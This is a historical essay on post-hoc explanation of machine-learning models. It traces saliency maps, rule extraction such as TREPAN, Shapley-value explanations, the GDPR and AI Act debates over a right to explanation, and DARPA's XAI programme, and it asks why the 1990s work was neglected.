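Simonyan and colleagues did not cite the 1995 saliency paper. They named a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues, on explaining individual classifications, as the precedent for their technique. Of the methods from the early 1990s, Klimasauskas's table for one loan applicant is closer to theirs than the brain maps are. The deletion approach also returned in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph and observed how the classifier's output changed. They did this for single photographs, whereas Mørch and colleagues had removed a point from every scan at once.

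Later surveys usually start with the image papers. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) credits Simonyan and colleagues with first proposing saliency maps to explain convolutional networks, which they used for photographs. This may well be right, but it doesn't mean they proposed the first saliency map for any neural network. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) uses Zeiler and Fergus as its example instead.

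### Which 1995 proposal?

Three works from 1995 could be meant when someone says that post-hoc explanation was proposed that year, and they did different things.

| Work | What it offered | What it explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mørch and colleagues | a map of important inputs | one trained network, over all its training scans |
| Craven and Shavlik (TREPAN) | a decision tree that imitates a network | a network's answers over its whole range of inputs |
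| Andrews and colleagues | a classification of methods and criteria for judging them | no particular network, since it reviewed ways of extracting rules |

Only the saliency map was designed purely to describe a network that stays in place, since TREPAN's tree can also replace the network.

A less well-known paper from the same year also belongs here. In *Extracting Explanations from Neural Networks*, Främling and Graillot proposed a way to explain networks to the people who use them for decisions such as where to build something that affects the environment. They argued that the explanations could often be better than those of expert systems. Främling's method, Contextual Importance and Utility, does not build an imitation of the network. Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, defines its two measures as

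importance = (highest output − lowest output) / (full range of the output)

utility = (actual output − lowest output) / (highest output − lowest output)

The highest and lowest outputs are those the network gives when one input varies and the others keep their current values. The network gave Anna 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose changing only her debts could move this output anywhere between 0.10 and 0.80. Debt then has an importance of 0.70 and a utility of 0.30, so it matters a lot and her present level is unfavourable. If changing only her time in the job could move the output between 0.28 and 0.48, its importance is 0.20 and its utility is 0.15, so her time in the job is even less favourable than her debts but matters less.

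Because the method tries a whole range of values, it can detect that an input matters even where the curve is flat and its slope is near zero. Främling admits that the method may try combinations that are impossible in reality or unlike anything in the training data. TREPAN's made-up applicants had the same problem.

Sources give different dates for this method. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024) dates its first presentation to 1992 and its formal definition to 1996, while another account gives 1995.

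Histories of the whole field differ more, partly because they date different things. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues date the term XAI to about 2016 and trace the work behind it to attempts to approximate a black box with a simpler model, citing Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper as an example. They trace readable models separately, and further back, to expert systems and early decision trees. This account puts TREPAN at or near the start of the line that led to XAI, but it leaves out sensitivity analysis, which doesn't require a simpler model. 1995 is also too late a starting date for simpler models that approximate a network, since Saito and Nakano were extracting rules from one in 1988.

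*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) begins with linear regression in the early nineteenth century, treats the importance scores in Breiman's random forests as a milestone, and says that the field took off around 2015. It cites the 1995 survey only as a source on extracting rules from weights. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) cites Baehrens and colleagues' 2010 paper and later work for explanations based on slopes. In *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI*, Främling (2020) finds it surprising that the current idea of XAI seems to date only from 2016, even though explanation had been a core topic in AI for decades.

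Post-hoc explanation has no agreed origin, and 1995 is a poor candidate for one. If the term means scoring the inputs of a network that stays in use, Garson and Klimasauskas had both published methods by 1991, and sensitivity analysis is older. Klimasauskas had also explained a single decision. The best case for 1995 is the narrower one that Mørch and colleagues showed how to map what a network relied on when it had tens of thousands of inputs and only 64 examples.

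## Was the work of 1995 neglected, and if so, why?

Specialists kept working on rule extraction after 1995, but few people outside their group used what they produced. Someone who reads only recent histories could wrongly conclude that researchers learned to explain neural networks around 1995 and then forgot about it for twenty years. The saliency map fared worse than rule extraction. Brain researchers kept developing it, but the image researchers who made saliency maps famous after 2013 seem to have started from other work.

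### Two counts that seem to disagree

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, searched academic databases and older surveys for papers presenting methods of extracting rules from feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from inputs to outputs. They kept 89 papers. The first dates from 1988 and many come from the 1990s, after which the numbers fell until a recent revival. They suggest the decline was "possibly" due to reduced interest in neural networks.

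Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, found something that looks like the opposite. They started with 5,119 papers on XAI and added every paper that cites, or is cited by, at least two of them. This gave them 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. For each year, they took all the papers published up to then and used a program to find groups that cite one another heavily. They then traced each group through time by counting the papers it shared with the groups of earlier years.

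In this study, a group of papers dissolves when its members' links to outside papers outweigh their links to one another. Of the 435 groups, 163 dissolved before 2023. One, on regression models, broke up after 2010 because papers on so many other topics cited its members. A group on neural networks split in two some time before 2005. The part on recurrent networks and related designs dissolved into applications and subfields, while the part on rule extraction kept growing steadily.

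The two findings are compatible because the studies count different things. El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted new papers in each year, while Cunningham and Greene kept a running total. If researchers publish ten papers a year for a decade and two a year for the next, annual output falls by 80 per cent, but the total still grows from 100 to 120. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also left out papers that apply an existing method and papers on extracting rules from other kinds of models. A 2007 paper on extracting rules from a different kind of black box could therefore add to Cunningham and Greene's total without being counted by El Mekkaoui and colleagues.

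Neither study gives yearly citations for TREPAN or the 1995 saliency paper, which would be the most direct measure of neglect. Cunningham and Greene's data would also probably omit a paper that everyone had forgotten, because such a paper would have few links to XAI research.

Cunningham and Greene measured how much newer research areas draw on older ones. Their score is the share of all possible citations between two areas that exist. If 20 per cent of the papers in one area each cite 10 per cent of the papers in another, the score is 2 per cent. Newer areas in computer vision cited the central topics of recent years more than the older foundations in statistics, computer science and psychology. Research on fairness was less uniform. The area on discrimination cited the methodological foundations more than the areas on hate speech and gender bias did. Overall, Cunningham and Greene judged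 that the transfer from the foundations to current topics was limited.

Specialists did not neglect rule extraction. Zhou was still calling it a hot topic in 2004, and researchers still use Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN as a benchmark. The neglect came mostly from people who might have used the methods, and later from people who worked on similar problems in other fields.

### Complaints from the specialists

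As early as 1999, two specialists, Craven and Shavlik, argued in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that rule extraction had made less of an impact than it should have, "despite being an actively researched area for nearly a decade". They still expected it to matter a great deal if researchers turned to several commonly overlooked issues.

Craven and Shavlik gave part of the reason in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997). They wrote that people who searched databases for useful patterns did not often use neural networks, because the models were hard to understand and took a long time to train. Rule extraction helps with the first problem but not the second, since it starts from a trained network.

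By 2000, after about ten years of work, researchers were still looking for criteria to predict when extraction would beat an ordinary decision tree. In Craven and Shavlik's 1995 tests, TREPAN's trees were 10.8 points more accurate than C4.5's on heart disease but only 1.1 points more accurate on protein coding. A bank that wanted readable rules could not know in advance how much extraction would help. It would have to train a network, extract a tree from it, train an ordinary tree as well, and compare the two, and the gain might be only about one point.

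Huysmans and colleagues made much the same complaint in the mid-2000s in *Using rule extraction to improve the comprehensibility of predictive models*. They wrote that neural networks and other new techniques had done very well in benchmark studies but had hardly spread beyond research settings, because fields such as medical diagnosis and credit scoring need explanations. They proposed rule extraction as the remedy, but it had existed for nearly twenty years by then and the problem remained. The people who needed explanations either had not heard of it or had not found it good enough.

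### Networks went out of fashion

A common explanation is that researchers lost interest in neural networks, and so in explaining them. Much of their attention went to support vector machines, whose standard version Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published in 1995, the same year as TREPAN. Such a machine keeps some of its training examples, called support vectors, and scores a new case by comparing it with each of them:

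score(*x*) = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + *b*

Here *x*ᵢ is a stored example, *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its outcome, *α*ᵢ is a weight learned in training, *K* measures how similar two cases are, and *b* is a constant. The sign of the score decides the answer. If Anna's bank used one, it might compare her with 300 past borrowers and add up the 300 weighted similarities, which a clerk would understand no better than the network.

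The change of fashion from neural networks to support vector machines is a likely cause of the decline that El Mekkaoui and colleagues found in papers on extracting rules from networks. The evidence is mostly that the dates match. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) still described support vector machines as the state of the art for classification.

The move away from neural networks is a much worse explanation for neglect in general. Support vector machines and random forests are black boxes too, so explanations were still needed after networks fell out of fashion. Methods such as TREPAN need only a model's outputs and would have worked on the new models without much change. Researchers did extend rule extraction to support vector machines. Diederich, who had co-written the 1995 survey, introduced a whole book on the subject, *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008), and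 took over the survey's criteria for judging rules.

The simplest method he describes is much like TREPAN, but without the invented examples. It divides the data into parts A and B and trains the support vector machine on A. It then runs the machine on the inputs in B and trains a decision tree on the machine's predictions.

Diederich tried this on 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf. The machines had learned to recognise an article's author, topic or emotional tone from its words. For one author, the extraction produced seven short rules with 17 conditions in total. One of them attributes an article to that author if it uses "market" rarely and "number" often.

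The rules for the other two tasks were less convincing. One of the topic rules has 11 conditions, each requiring a word such as "oil", "investor" or "Jordan" to be infrequent. A person can read this rule easily and still find out almost nothing about what the machine had learned. For emotional tone, the tree was wrong on 1.7 per cent of the examples it had learned from, but on 13.3 per cent in cross-validation (repeated tests on examples held back from training), where it missed almost every article with that tone. Only eight of the 120 articles had the tone, so a rule that always answered "no" would have been wrong on 6.7 per cent.

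Support vector machines are designed for data with many features, such as text, speech and images, but most rule-extraction studies used standard test problems with few features. Diederich therefore thought their results were not very meaningful. Using more features was hard even in his own experiment, where the tree learner could not cope with the full vocabulary and he gave it only the first 200 words.

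Credit scoring suited these methods better because lenders use relatively few facts about each applicant. In Martens, Baesens and colleagues (2007), *Comprehensible Credit Scoring Models Using Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, the extracted rules lost only a small percentage of the original support vector machine's performance. The 2009 method by Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel added invented examples again, but concentrated them near the support vectors, where the classification is most likely to change. TREPAN had invented applicants wherever real ones were common, so many of its queries were about clear-cut cases. A later version looked for cases in which the model had low confidence, so it worked for any black box. Its developers tested it on networks, support vector machines and random forests across 25 datasets.

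### Rules too long to read

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give a different reason. They describe rule extraction as popular throughout the 1990s and early 2000s. But as networks grew, so did the number of rules needed to describe them, and beyond a certain size the extracted rules and trees no longer helped people understand the networks. In their account, researchers therefore turned to visualisation in the 2000s. When much larger networks arrived after 2012, the old methods either could not run on them or gave results nobody could interpret.

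The length of extracted rule sets had been a problem from the start. In 1988, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one output, and Thrun's rules for a robot arm still had gaps after 10,000. Diederich, who wanted the field to succeed, conceded that large extracted rule sets "offer limited or no explanation capability". He compared them with the explanations that expert systems had produced from badly organised rule bases, where a single rule might have hundreds of conditions.

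It is harder to show that length caused the decline around 2000, because the networks people wanted to explain had not suddenly become enormous. Craven's ensemble for telephone faults, which was large for its time, had about 10,800 adjustable numbers, and TREPAN described it reasonably well with fewer than ten questions. AlexNet, the image network that started the boom in 2012, had about 60 million adjustable numbers. Network size therefore explains very well why image researchers did not take up rule extraction after 2012, but it explains less well why fewer people were working on it ten years earlier.

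AlexNet's inputs were also a problem, regardless of the network's size. A clerk can understand a rule about Anna's debts, but a rule about the brightness of pixel 20,417 would mean nothing to anyone, even if it were short and perfectly faithful. Diederich's word rules already had this problem in part. Each word has a meaning, but the rules took words out of context and combined them with unrelated ones.

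Researchers also had little idea how long a model could be before people struggled to understand it, because they usually counted rules and conditions instead of testing people. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) did test people, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. They began by observing that most research was still about accuracy and comparatively little about comprehensibility. They gave people problems to solve using a decision table, a tree or a set of rules. People who used the tables answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence, and most preferred them. By then researchers had been extracting trees and rules for over twenty years, largely assuming that people could use these forms best.

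### Simple models where reasons mattered

Perhaps few people needed rule extraction because those who had to give reasons already used models they could read. In the best-documented case, the pneumonia project, the team chose logistic regression over a neural network that was at least as accurate.

Credit scoring seems to have gone the same way. According to Martens and colleagues, the opacity of support vector machines kept them out of many practical uses, including credit and medicine. If so, lenders and doctors were avoiding black boxes rather than using them without explanations. This was sensible if the loss of accuracy was small, as it was on most of Holte's datasets and for the hospital patients with pneumonia.

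Löfström and Johansson point out that many studies have found extracted models to be more accurate than readable models learned directly from the data. A bank that already used a tree could in principle have switched to a more accurate one without giving up readability. We don't know why so few did. Plausible reasons are that the gain was uncertain, that the method required expertise in networks as well as trees, and that a risk manager might not trust a tree trained on another model's predictions instead of real repayments. There is little direct evidence for any of these.

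### Was there no law?

The law already required lenders to explain some credit decisions in 1995, and credit was the example that researchers used most. It is therefore wrong, for credit, to suggest that the work was neglected because nobody had to explain a model's decisions until recently. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give refused applicants the reasons if they ask. The European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995, and Article 12 gave people a right to know the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. Martens and colleagues described comprehensibility in credit scoring as "a key requirement and even a regulatory recommendation".

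So lenders had both a legal reason to explain their decisions and published methods for doing it. The rules most likely discouraged lenders from using black boxes, which would have reduced the demand for methods of explaining them. A law requiring reasons creates demand for post-hoc explanation only if people insist on using black boxes anyway, and in the 1990s the extra accuracy was rarely large enough for lenders to insist.

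Outside credit, weak law is a more plausible reason for the neglect. No comparable rule required a factory or a telephone company to explain its models, and Craven's telephone-fault ensemble could have gone into use without any explanation. Still, weak law can't be the main reason if extraction also failed to catch on where the law was stricter.

### Different words for the same problem

Later researchers did have black boxes to explain, but some of them probably didn't find the earlier work. A search for "explainable AI" or "interpretability" would miss 1990s papers that used the terms "comprehensibility" and "rule extraction". Cunningham and Greene had to extend their original set of papers partly because many of the earliest relevant works use terms other than "XAI".

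They also trained a statistical model to predict how often two groups of papers would cite each other, based on how similar their texts were and how similarly they cited other groups. When a pair had far fewer citations than predicted, they called this a knowledge gap. For research on visual analytics, one of the five widest gaps was with a group whose most typical words include "comprehensibility", "classification" and "support vector". Researchers in both groups were trying to help people understand models.

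This is decent evidence that the separation existed, but it doesn't establish the cause. Researchers might have overlooked the older papers because of the vocabulary used in them, or because they appeared in unfamiliar journals and conferences. Researchers might also have known about the papers and seen no use for them. For example, an image researcher who had read about TREPAN would have had good reason not to use it in 2013.

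That excuse is weaker for ideas that did not depend on the type of model. Swartout and Moore's 1993 desiderata apply equally well to expert systems and photograph classifiers. In 2016 Lipton drew up a new list: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Much of it overlaps with fidelity, understandability and sufficiency from the 1993 list, though Lipton apparently did not draw on that list. Lipton omits the two practical requirements from 1993, on development effort and speed. Some popular explanation methods have since turned out to need thousands of runs of the model for each prediction they explain.

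The work of 1995 may have been neglected simply because the field grew so fast. When hundreds of new papers appear each month, researchers who try to keep up have little time to read papers from twenty years ago. This is a guess about how researchers spend their time, but a plausible one.

### Brain maps with a margin of error

Researchers in neuroimaging never stopped explaining networks, because they trained them in order to get the explanation. After the 1995 saliency map, they developed maps based on sensitivity and displayed both kinds in three-dimensional models of the brain that a neuroscientist could navigate. They also studied how much a map would change if the experiment were repeated, a problem that most later work on saliency maps paid little attention to.

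With 64 scans from eight people, a bright point on the map could easily be an accident. To estimate how reliable each point is, a framework called NPAIRS divides the people at random into two halves, trains a separate model on each half and draws a map from each model, then repeats this with many different splits. Points that stay bright in every map are probably real, rather than noise that shows up in only some. Dividing each point's average score by its standard deviation (a measure of how much the score varies) gives a single map that reflects both the size of the score and its consistency.

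Suppose one point has an average score of 8 and a standard deviation of 8, and another has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The first point looks more important on an ordinary map. Dividing each average by its standard deviation gives the first point a score of 1 and the second a score of 5, so a neuroscientist would look at the second point first.

Splitting the data deals with the uncertainty from having few scans. The choice of method creates another kind of uncertainty, as the conflicting slopes and deletions in the loan example showed. Neuroimaging researchers compared nine ways of analysing the same scans to see how much the resulting maps differed. They could not simply average the maps because each method has its own scale. They later found a way to put the maps on a common scale, so that an average could show what they had in common.

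These checks catch maps that are mostly noise, and they require no knowledge of what the network's output actually depends on. They don't prove that a map is faithful to the network, because both halves of the data can contain the same misleading pattern and all nine methods can have the same flaw. Researchers have also used these tools outside brain imaging, on a system that supports the diagnosis of skin cancer. If any of the earlier work is a lost insight, these checks are a better candidate than TREPAN, because the people who drew saliency maps of photographs after 2013 could also have trained a model on each half of their data and compared the maps.

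### One prediction at a time

Almost all rule extraction was global. Of the 81 distinct methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues identified, 78 describe a whole network and three explain a single prediction. A refused applicant such as Anna mostly wants to know about her own case. Between 2008 and 2014, several researchers worked directly on explaining individual predictions, with methods that leave the model in use and don't try to imitate all of it.

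Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), asked how a prediction would change if one fact were unknown. Most models can't run with a missing input, so they replaced the fact with each of its possible values in turn and averaged the results, giving more weight to the commoner values:

*p*(*y* | *x* without *A*) = Σₛ *p*(*A* = *a*ₛ) × *p*(*y* | *x* with *A* = *a*ₛ)

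Suppose Anna has high debts and a model gives her a 60 per cent chance of default. If everything else about her stayed the same, the model would give her 20 per cent with low debts and 40 per cent with medium debts. Half of all applicants have low debts, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent high, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 34 per cent. Her debts therefore account for 60 − 34 = 26 percentage points. Klimasauskas had done something close to this in 1991, but he chose the size of each change himself, whereas here the data determine it.

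The method fails when two facts are each sufficient for the result. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has high debts or a short time in the job, and Anna has both. Changing either fact alone makes no difference, because the other still leads to refusal. Both facts therefore get a score of zero, although together they are the entire reason for the refusal. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko were aware of this weakness.

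Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved it in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. In their version, the players are the facts about Anna, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for her and the average prediction.

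Suppose the same model outputs 1 for refusal and 0 for a loan, and each condition is true of half the applicants, independently of the other. The table shows the average output when some facts are fixed at Anna's values and the rest vary as they do among all applicants.

| Facts fixed at Anna's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| debts | 1 |
| time in job | 1 |
| both | 1 |

We can fix the facts one at a time, in either order. Whichever comes first, debts or time in the job, raises the output by 0.25, and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value is a fact's average contribution over all possible orders, so each fact gets 0.125. The two values add up to 0.25, exactly the gap between Anna's result and the average.

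Five facts about a borrower give only 32 combinations, but the 46 findings in the pneumonia records would give about 70 trillion, too many to try them all. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated the value by sampling. To score Anna's debts, the program picks a random order of the facts and a random other applicant. It builds a mixed applicant with Anna's values for every fact that comes before debts in that order and the other applicant's values for every fact after. It runs the model on this mixed applicant twice, once with Anna's debts and once with the other applicant's, and records the difference between the two results. The average of many such differences approaches the Shapley value, though the mixed applicants can be as unrealistic as the ones TREPAN invented.

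In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010), which Simonyan and colleagues later named as their precedent, David Baehrens and colleagues explained a prediction by the slope of the class probability at that point. The slope for each input shows whether increasing that input would make the class more or less likely. For models with no useful slope, such as those that copy the answer of the most similar known case, they fitted a smooth imitation to the model's answers and used its slope. They applied the method to predictions of whether chemical compounds cause mutations, where chemists could compare the explanations with structures they already knew to be harmful or protective. The method had the same weakness on flat curves as the slope methods of the 1990s.

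Štrumbelj and Kononenko also tested whether their explanations helped people understand a model. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014) reports a controlled experiment with 122 participants, whose understanding seemed to improve when they saw the explanations. Few researchers in the 1990s had tried anything like this. By 2014, two years before many histories begin, people could explain single predictions of almost any model that used a modest number of meaningful inputs.

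## What brought explanation back to attention around 2016?

Deep learning probably did most to bring explanation back. After 2012, people who worked with images had black boxes far more accurate than any model they could read, so they kept using them and looked for ways to explain them. This revival had already begun when two events in 2016 drew new people to the subject. The European Union adopted a data protection law that many people thought required explanations, and a US military agency announced a research programme on explainable AI.

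| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition competition |
| 2013 | Simonyan and colleagues, and Zeiler and Fergus, publish ways to explain image networks |
| February 2016 | The first version of the paper on LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, appears |
| April 2016 | The EU adopts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| June 2016 | Researchers hold a workshop on interpretability at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference |
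| August 2016 | The US agency DARPA announces its XAI programme |
| 2017 | Research under DARPA's programme begins |
| May 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply |

### Networks too accurate to give up

In the ImageNet competition, each program had five guesses at what a photograph showed. In 2012, AlexNet failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs and the runner-up on 26.2 per cent. The pneumonia team had lost little accuracy by choosing a model it could correct, but image researchers had no such choice, because no readable model came close to AlexNet's accuracy.

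Explanations of image networks followed within about a year. Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what AlexNet's units responded to, used them to find weaknesses in its design, and lowered its error by changing the design. Developers therefore had their own use for explanations before any law required them or any programme funded them.

Confalonieri and colleagues also credit the successes of machine learning with reviving interest in explanation, which they say had faded along with expert systems after the mid-1980s. Their account leaves out the rule extraction of the 1990s, but it fits the dates. Molnar and colleagues also say that interest took off a few years after the ImageNet win.

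### What the regulation requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision.

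Articles 13 to 15 require a company that makes such decisions to tell people so and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

If Anna's bank let its network refuse her without human involvement, Article 22 would apply. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a clerk really reconsidered every application, the refusal might fall outside the article.

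Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman made the law famous among machine-learning researchers. They argued that it would in effect create a "right to explanation", letting people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them, and they saw this as an opportunity for computer scientists. Their paper appeared at the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning at ICML 2016 in New York, according to *Do Algorithms Rule the World?* (2018). Lipton presented his essay on the meanings of interpretability at the same workshop.

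The claim that people have a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions spread quickly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), who disputed it in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, found versions of it in work by other researchers, a report by a House of Commons committee, guidance from the British data protection regulator and magazines such as *Wired*.

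Wachter and colleagues based their argument on a distinction between two kinds of explanation. A company can explain how its system works in general, such as which facts it considers, or how it reached a specific decision, such as how much a person's debts counted against them. It can give the first kind at any time, but normally it can give the second only after the decision. The researchers concluded that the GDPR guarantees only a right to the first kind, which they called a "right to be informed". An earlier draft of the regulation had included a right to have specific decisions explained, and legislators seem to have left it out of the binding text on purpose. Even if that right existed, it would cover only fully automated decisions with significant effects.

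They allowed one exception, for a company that uses a simple model and discloses all of it, because people can then work out the reasons for a specific decision in advance. If the bank had published its list of three rules, Anna could have predicted her refusal before applying. The two readings of the law therefore differ most for black-box models.

Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They accepted that no single provision is called a right to explanation, but denied that the right is "illusory", because Articles 13 to 15 require meaningful information. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. To contest her refusal, Anna would need to know more than which five facts the bank looks at.

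### What the courts and the AI Act added

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. An agency that only calculates a score could claim that the lender makes the decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court did not decide how much the agency must explain.

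*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too weak. The firm that produced the score told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this answer inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done enough.

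She went to court again, and the new court appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. It also included scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's answers.

The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the firm had reached its result, clear enough for her to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The firm must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, the news service MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If the firm thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit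 the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

The Court added that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, so Anna's bank could not comply just by sending her the network's 141 weights and constants. The Court also suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Klimasauskas had produced this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, for a refused loan in 1991. The ruling is close to what Goodman and Flaxman had predicted, although the Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15, on access to information.

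Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates an explicit right to explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so Anna would still have this right even if a clerk had approved the network's answer.

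### DARPA's programme and the name XAI

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research that the US military might use, announced its XAI programme. Research began in 2017 and lasted four years, as Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) note in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their reasons to a user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future.

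In its call for proposals, DARPA suggested three strategies. Researchers could alter deep networks so that they learned features people understood, learn models that were readable from the start, or treat any model as a black box and infer an approximate readable model from its behaviour. The second is intrinsic interpretability, and the third, which DARPA called "model induction", is what Craven and Shavlik had done with TREPAN. DARPA therefore counted models that were readable from the start as explainable AI, although many people later used the term only for explaining black boxes that stay in use.

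When the programme ended in 2021, its managers published a retrospective. It found, as Allana and colleagues repeat, that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. This preference, like that of the physicians in the MYCIN survey, doesn't show that explanations help users. The retrospective also found that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

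The name "XAI" is older than DARPA's programme, which made it common. Michael van Lent and two colleagues used it in 2004 for part of a US Army training game in which players could ask simulated soldiers to explain what they had done. Rudin and colleagues consider the name misleading because people use it both for explaining black boxes and for building models that need no explanation.

### Counting the papers

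Molnar and colleagues based their date of 2015 on August 2020 data for the phrases "Interpretable Machine Learning" and "Explainable AI" from Web of Science, a database of academic papers, and from Google searches. They describe the Web of Science figures as numbers of papers in their text but as numbers of citations in the caption to their graph. The difference affects the dating because citations also reflect how many later researchers read a paper. Google's figures show a phrase's popularity relative to its own peak, not the number of people who searched for it.

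A more recent count gives a later start. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) searched the Scopus database for English-language journal articles published from 2015 to 2025 with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. They found 3,629, the earliest from 2017.

The two dates are two years apart mainly because the searches differ. The Scopus search left out the phrase "interpretable machine learning" and excluded conference papers. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and journals are often slower. The search misses the original papers on LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, both because they were conference papers and because their titles contain none of the three phrases. The count measures when journals adopted the name, which was later than when researchers took up the problem.

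Neither count is divided by the total number of machine-learning papers, which also grew greatly. If that total grew fivefold and the share on explanation stayed the same, the number of papers on explanation would also grow fivefold.

### A new name for old work?

A search for a new name is bound to show growth from almost nothing. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper on explaining predictions with game theory would not appear in the Scopus count even if the search went back that far, because it doesn't use the name. The new name can therefore explain why the research appears to start when it does.

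It accounts much less well for the size of the increase. Even if all 89 rule-extraction papers that El Mekkaoui and colleagues found had used "XAI" in their titles, they would equal only about 2.5 per cent of the articles in the Scopus count. Rule extraction is just one of the older lines of work, but the others would have to be very large to make up the difference.

Relabelling is harder to rule out among papers that apply existing methods. Around 2010, an ecologist might have trained a random forest and ranked its inputs with Breiman's scrambling method, without calling this explainable AI. A similar study today might use SHAP and put "XAI" in the title. Counting titles can't separate such papers from new work. It also misses work on readable models, because the researchers who build them often avoid the term.

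### What the new papers cite

Aria and colleagues also sorted 3,488 of the articles into 22 groups by the earlier works they cite. Four of the largest groups together hold 45 per cent of the articles and show what the new literature relies on.

| Works the group mainly cites | Articles |
|---|---|
| Surveys and conceptual papers on explanation and black boxes | 475 |
| Grad-CAM and similar maps for images, and the networks they explain | 434 |
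| Random forests, gradient boosting and related methods | 380 |
| LIME and SHAP | 284 |

Grad-CAM, from 2017, highlights the regions of a picture that raise a network's score for a class, so it belongs with the saliency maps of 2013. Gradient boosting combines many trees, as a random forest does, but each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The last row understates how common SHAP is, because many articles in the third group use it to explain such models. None of the 22 group names mentions rule extraction.

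These groups are approximate. Repeated runs of the sorting program agreed only moderately (0.55 on a scale where 1 means identical groups). Scopus also records the same cited work under several spellings, and merging these changed the groups almost completely. Some results stayed the same when the program's main setting changed. Articles that rely on Grad-CAM often concern brain tumours or plant diseases, and articles that rely on tree ensembles often concern mapping or financial fraud.

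The third group suggests that deep learning was not the only cause of the renewed interest in explanation. Breiman published random forests in 2001, and by 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko could explain individual predictions from these models. Since the models and a way to explain them already existed, something else must have made people want explanations or made them easier to produce. Free software is a plausible cause, since Molnar and colleagues list several packages that let people apply explanation methods without programming them from scratch.

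### Was 2016 a turning point?

Much of what people associate with 2016 began earlier. Image researchers were explaining deep networks by 2013, and Caruana and colleagues published their readable pneumonia model in 2015. According to DARPA's retrospective, the agency formulated its programme that same year. The programme was therefore partly a response to the growing use of black boxes and can't have started the revival, though it gave researchers money and a name for their work.

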